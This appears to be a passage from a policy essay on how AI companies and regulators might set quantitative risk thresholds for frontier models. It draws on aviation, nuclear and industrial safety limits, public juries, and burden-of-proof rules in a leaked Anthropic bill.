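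Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much an audit reveals depends on what the auditor checks. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether the results were good. An auditor with the same brief could confirm that a company blocked every request scoring above its cutoff without assessing whether the cutoff was sensible. If the auditor also measured error rates at that cutoff and at nearby ones, outsiders could begin to estimate how much weight the company gives false positives relative to false negatives.

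Companies can reasonably object that publishing exact cutoffs would help attackers. Error rates are less sensitive, and Anthropic has published some for its classifiers without obvious harm. Where even error rates are too revealing, companies could share them confidentially with a regulator.

In each of its voluntary risk reports, Anthropic has to explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. No state requires this explanation. It is the nearest thing to a stated cost ratio in any of the three companies' policies, although it covers all the models together and doesn't have to include a number.

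### Setting a limit on the probability of harm

Most of these policies set capability thresholds. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider the more direct approach of stating how much risk is too much. For example, the limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler et al. think such limits are better founded than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably, so they recommend that companies set a risk threshold first, use it to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

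An example shows how the first step leads to the second. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may cause at most one extra biological attack per 1,000 years. Suppose also that ten people a year would try to use the model for an attack, and that its full help would raise each person's chance of success by two percentage points. Without safeguards, the model would cause 0.2 extra attacks a year, so the safeguards must stop 99.5% of the attempts to stay within the limit. A weaker model that raised the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points would just meet the limit without safeguards, so the capability threshold lies at that level of help.

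*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) develops a similar idea. A developer states how much risk it will tolerate, then sets one threshold for dangerous abilities and another for the strength of the safeguards, so that the two thresholds together keep the risk below that level.

Anthropic tuned its weapons classifiers by limiting refusals and accepting whatever recall that allowed. A risk threshold instead limits the harm from misses and accepts whatever refusals result, so its weakness is that it puts no limit on false positives. If the only way to stop 99.5% of attempts were to block every biology request, a company that followed the threshold would have to do that or withhold the model, however much medical research that prevented. Whoever sets the threshold has to consider false positives when setting it, because nobody will weigh them later.

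### Figures from aviation, nuclear power and industrial safety

Aviation regulators require that any single failure that could destroy an airliner happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gives one in ten million. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each. Anyone can check and dispute these steps, which isn't true of Anthropic's limits on refusals.

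In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead decided that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death, or about one death per two million people a year. Nobody can measure such a small risk directly, so the regulator's staff use a more practical benchmark, which is that a reactor's core should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. This benchmark plays the same role as the capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues want companies to derive.

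Britain's Health and Safety Executive comes closest to weighing both errors. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it treats a member of the public's annual risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, a company must keep reducing the risk and may stop only when the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, a test that deliberately favours safety.

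The same document suggests that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's definition of a catastrophic risk uses almost the same number of casualties but attaches no probability to it, so developers have to decide for themselves what probability is acceptable.

These figures can't be applied to AI unchanged. A 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death is tolerable for the few thousand people who live near a factory, but if an AI model imposed it on everyone in the world, about 800,000 people would die each year on average. An AI limit would have to cover total harm as well as the risk to each person, and it would have to apply to all models together, since ten companies that each reached the limit would create ten times the intended risk.

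### Who would pick the number

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. A regulator could set the limit and leave each company to find the cheapest way of meeting it, but the regulator would then depend on the company's estimates. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes stronger public institutions that could test models before release and support independent assessments. Such tests would help a regulator notice when a company's estimate was too optimistic.

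Members of the public have deliberated about this kind of trade-off before. *Making policy decisions about population screening for breast cancer* (Paul et al., 2008) describes a citizens' jury of New Zealand women in their forties who considered whether the government should offer free mammograms to all women their age. Most favoured screening at first, but after hearing evidence about its benefits and harms, including false positives, the jury voted against it. One small jury doesn't show what the public would choose, but it shows that people without medical training can change their minds about an error trade-off for relevant reasons.

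AI companies have consulted the public on other questions. In 2023, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for a chatbot. A similar group could consider how many biology students a filter may block to stop one attacker. However, the women on the jury would themselves be affected by both kinds of error. To come close to that, an AI jury would need biologists as well as members of the public.

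### Whether the probabilities are too uncertain

The strongest objection to a risk threshold is that nobody knows the probabilities. Aviation regulators had decades of crashes to count, whereas no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these policies describe. Attackers adapt, and each new model may behave differently from the last. In the invented example, the safeguards would have to stop 95% of attempts if one person attempted an attack each year, and 99.95% if 100 people did. A company could choose whichever assumption made its model acceptable, and people might trust the result too much because it looks precise. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

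A company that refuses to state a probability still acts on an assumed one, and leaving the number out makes the assumption harder to criticise. OpenAI already estimates these probabilities internally, so the practical question is whether it should share them with anyone else.

Stating a figure also lets people find out if it is wrong. The world's power reactors have had five core meltdowns in roughly 20,000 years of combined operation, or one per 4,000 years, which is more than twice the rate in the American benchmark. The comparison is rough, since the benchmark applies to American reactors and three of the meltdowns happened at one Japanese plant after one tsunami. Even so, it gives engineers a reason to ask which causes their estimates left out. If a company promises only to keep risk "acceptable", nobody can check its promise this way.

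The uncertainty is a reason not to let a single estimate decide the matter. It supports the cautious approach that Koessler and colleagues recommend, which is to use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds and to rely on them more directly only as they become more reliable. Regulators could begin with quantities that companies can measure now, such as the share of a standard set of attacks that a filter catches. They would also need a rule for what to do when plausible estimates fall on both sides of the limit.

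### The burden of proof and Anthropic's leaked bill

That rule is a burden of proof, and it can matter more than the limit. Suppose the law forbids releasing a model with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which implies that a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose also that every estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Who has to prove their case | When the model stays off the market | Implied cost ratio |
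|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the best estimate decides | Best estimate above 1% | 99 |
| The government, that the risk is above 1% | Best estimate above 10% | 9 |
| The developer, that the risk is below 1% | Best estimate above 0.1% | 999 |

If the government has the burden of proof, it must show that even the lowest plausible estimate of the risk is above 1%, while a developer with that burden must show that even the highest is below 1%. Shifting the burden between them changes the weight given to a missed danger by a factor of 111, and this factor grows with uncertainty about the risk.

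In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

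The bill's standard favours release in three ways. The government has to prove its case, although the developer holds most of the evidence and can withhold some of it. The danger has to be catastrophic. It also has to be imminent, which could exclude a model that is likely to help somebody build a weapon in two years, just as OpenAI's old threshold for calling the police may have excluded an attack that was eight months away. If a court took "imminent catastrophic risk" to mean at least a 10% chance of disaster within months, it would be treating the release of a dangerous model as only nine times as bad as blocking a safe one. That ratio is very hard to defend for an event that could kill thousands of people.

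There are good reasons to involve a court. Officials can make mistakes or favour one company over another, and a wrongly blocked model harms its users as well as its developer. If Anthropic's account of the June export controls is right, a hearing might have spared Fable 5's users most of those 19 days.

But a court can protect developers without setting such a high standard. American judges can grant a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts up to 14 days, before hearing the full case. An AI law could similarly let the government stop a release for two weeks on moderate evidence and require stronger evidence for anything longer. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a model's risks once an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", without having to show that a disaster is near.

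The leaked bill leaves other gaps in the oversight of companies. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it, so it isn't clear whether requirements such as Illinois's audits would still apply.

The bill also differs from what Anthropic recommends elsewhere. Anthropic's own policy leaves the burden of proof with the developer and says it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. OpenAI's proposed safety cases would also put the burden on the developer. Under the leaked bill, a developer that failed to persuade anyone its model was safe could still release it unless the government persuaded a judge to stop the release.
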